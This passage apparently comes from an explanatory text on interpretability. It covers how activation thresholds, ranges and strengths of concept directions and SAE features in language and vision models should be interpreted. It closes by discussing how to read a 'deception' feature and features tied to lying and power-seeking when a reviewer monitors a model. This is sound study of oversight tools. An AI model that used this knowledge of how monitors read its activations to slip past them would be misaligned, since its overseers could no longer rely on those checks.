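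With directions learned by a linear classifier in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, the rule had an F1 of 0.83 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. The best alternative, asking the model directly whether the concept was present, scored 0.69. On GoEmotions, a set of texts labelled with emotions, the rule scored 0.45 and the best alternative 0.35. SuperActivators are therefore better evidence than the alternatives, but an F1 of 0.45 still means many mistakes.

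The researchers also set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the concept's tokens exceeded it. For most concepts, F1 was highest when this share was 5–10%. A fixed share of 10% beat the best alternative on seven of eight datasets.

One strong token is enough to detect a concept, even if the threshold excludes 90% of the tokens that belong to it. Suppose a dog covers 30 tokens of a photograph and each has a 10% chance of passing the threshold. If the chances are independent, at least one token will pass 96% of the time. If the photograph has no dog and each of its 500 tokens has a 0.01% chance of passing, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. If a lower threshold raises each token's chance to 1%, the chance of a false alarm rises to 99%. Real tokens in the same photograph are not independent, but using the maximum score still makes false alarms more likely in long prompts because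 more tokens have a chance to pass.

Goldberg and colleagues explain the tail by how attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens, can amplify high scores. In their simplified model, a token's new score is

new s_i = s_i + λ × Σ_j α_ij s_j

where λ is the strength of the effect and α_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j. The weights come from a softmax over γ × s_i × s_j, where γ is another constant, so high-scoring tokens give more weight to each other. Suppose that one token scores 2, another scores 1 and eighteen score 0, with λ = 0.5 and γ = 1. After one step, the scores are about 2.73, 1.31 and 0.08. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.42, while the gap between the second and the rest has grown only to 1.24. After many steps, the relative differences among the highest scores shrink again, but the researchers find that real models have too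 few layers for this to happen fully.

SAE features were the one exception. Detection with them was competitive, but F1 was about the same whichever share of the tail the researchers used, so the 5–10% figure should not be applied to them. The researchers suggest that SAE training has already removed many weak activations. The stable F1 is compatible with Anthropic's finding that strong activations are more specific, because a higher threshold can reduce false alarms and increase misses by amounts that leave F1 unchanged.

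### A separate name for each range

Another option is to keep the weaker activations and describe them separately. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) did this for neurons in image models in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Earlier methods described a neuron using only its highest activations, typically the top 0.5%. La Rosa and colleagues grouped all of a neuron's non-zero activations into clusters, each covering a range of strengths. For each range, they searched for the combination of labelled concepts, such as "car or bus, but not road", that best matched the image regions with activations in that range.

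The researchers measure a match with the intersection over union introduced earlier, calculated separately for each range of activation strengths. If 200 locations have an activation in the range, 300 fit the description and 100 do both, the score is 100 / 400, or 0.25. The researchers also report activation coverage, the share of activations in the range that fit the description, which here is 100 / 200, or 50%. Coverage is more useful for interpreting a particular activation strength.

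Changing the threshold also changed the kinds of concepts in the descriptions. In preliminary tests, the models used several activation ranges when making decisions, so the lower ranges were not just noise. But longer descriptions can artificially raise the intersection over union, and searching five ranges gives five chances of finding an accidental match. Each range's description therefore needs to be tested on new images.

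*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) provides evidence that activation ranges can matter in language models. The researchers tried to remove a category from a model by suppressing selected neurons, either completely or only within the range associated with the category. For five of six categories, accuracy on the target fell by almost the same amount with both methods. But complete suppression raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.9 to 3.6, while suppression within the range raised it by 0.6 to 0.8, evidently because values outside the range have other functions.

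A lower range can also indicate a different category rather than a weaker case of the same one. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, examined how strongly units in two language models and their JumpReLU SAEs were active on different categories of text. Some features were active on several categories but at clearly different strengths. If f(x | c) is how common strength x is within category c, the probability of c given x is

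P(c | x) = f(x | c) / Σ_m f(x | c_m)

where the sum covers all the categories. Suppose that a feature's strength averages 60 on sports news and 30 on business news, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. A strength of 45 is equally likely to come from either, while 55 gives a 95% probability of sports. A strength of 30 is good evidence of business news, although a reader who knew the feature only by its strongest examples would call it a weak sign of sport.

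The formula assumes that all categories are equally common. If business articles outnumber sports articles ten to one, a strength of 55 gives a 67% probability of sports, not 95%. The formula also covers only the listed categories, so it would still assign an article about the weather to sports or business.

The researchers scored how well activation strengths distinguish categories on a scale from 0 to 1. On news articles in four categories, the average was 0.37 for Gemma-2-2B's neurons, 0.65 for a smaller SAE and 0.71 for a larger one. Any unit active on only one category automatically scored 1, so some of the improvement may come from features that are simply off for the other categories.

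### Reading low, middle and high strength

Each feature needs its own boundaries between low, middle and high activation, set using labelled examples from across its range, because a strength of 5 may be the maximum for one feature and near the bottom of the range for another. For the invented bridge feature, a useful report would be "strength 0.6, in the top 8% of active tokens, where 78 of 80 examples were about the bridge".

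At low strength, "the feature is active" means only that the SAE used that direction in its reconstruction. The concept may be present, but a related idea, interference or something the feature's name does not cover could equally have caused the activation. A low score does not show that the concept is absent either, because many genuine examples also have low scores. A reviewer who sees only a weak "deception" activation should therefore read the text before drawing any conclusion about deception.

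When a feature activates at middle strength, the passage is often more likely to be about a related subject than the one the feature is named for. The bridge feature, for example, activates on other landmarks at this strength. It is reasonable to use such activations to choose which passages to read. Saying what a passage contains requires either a description of the feature tested at that strength or a probability based on labelled examples with a suitable base rate.

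When a feature activates strongly, the concept it is named for is probably present in the text if tests of the feature's strongest activations support the name, as they did for the bridge feature. But for a feature such as "deception", the presence of the concept may mean only that the text discusses deception. Templeton and colleagues, who found features related to lying and power-seeking, warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A "deception" feature that activated strongly on a novel about a con artist would fit its name even if the model were not lying.
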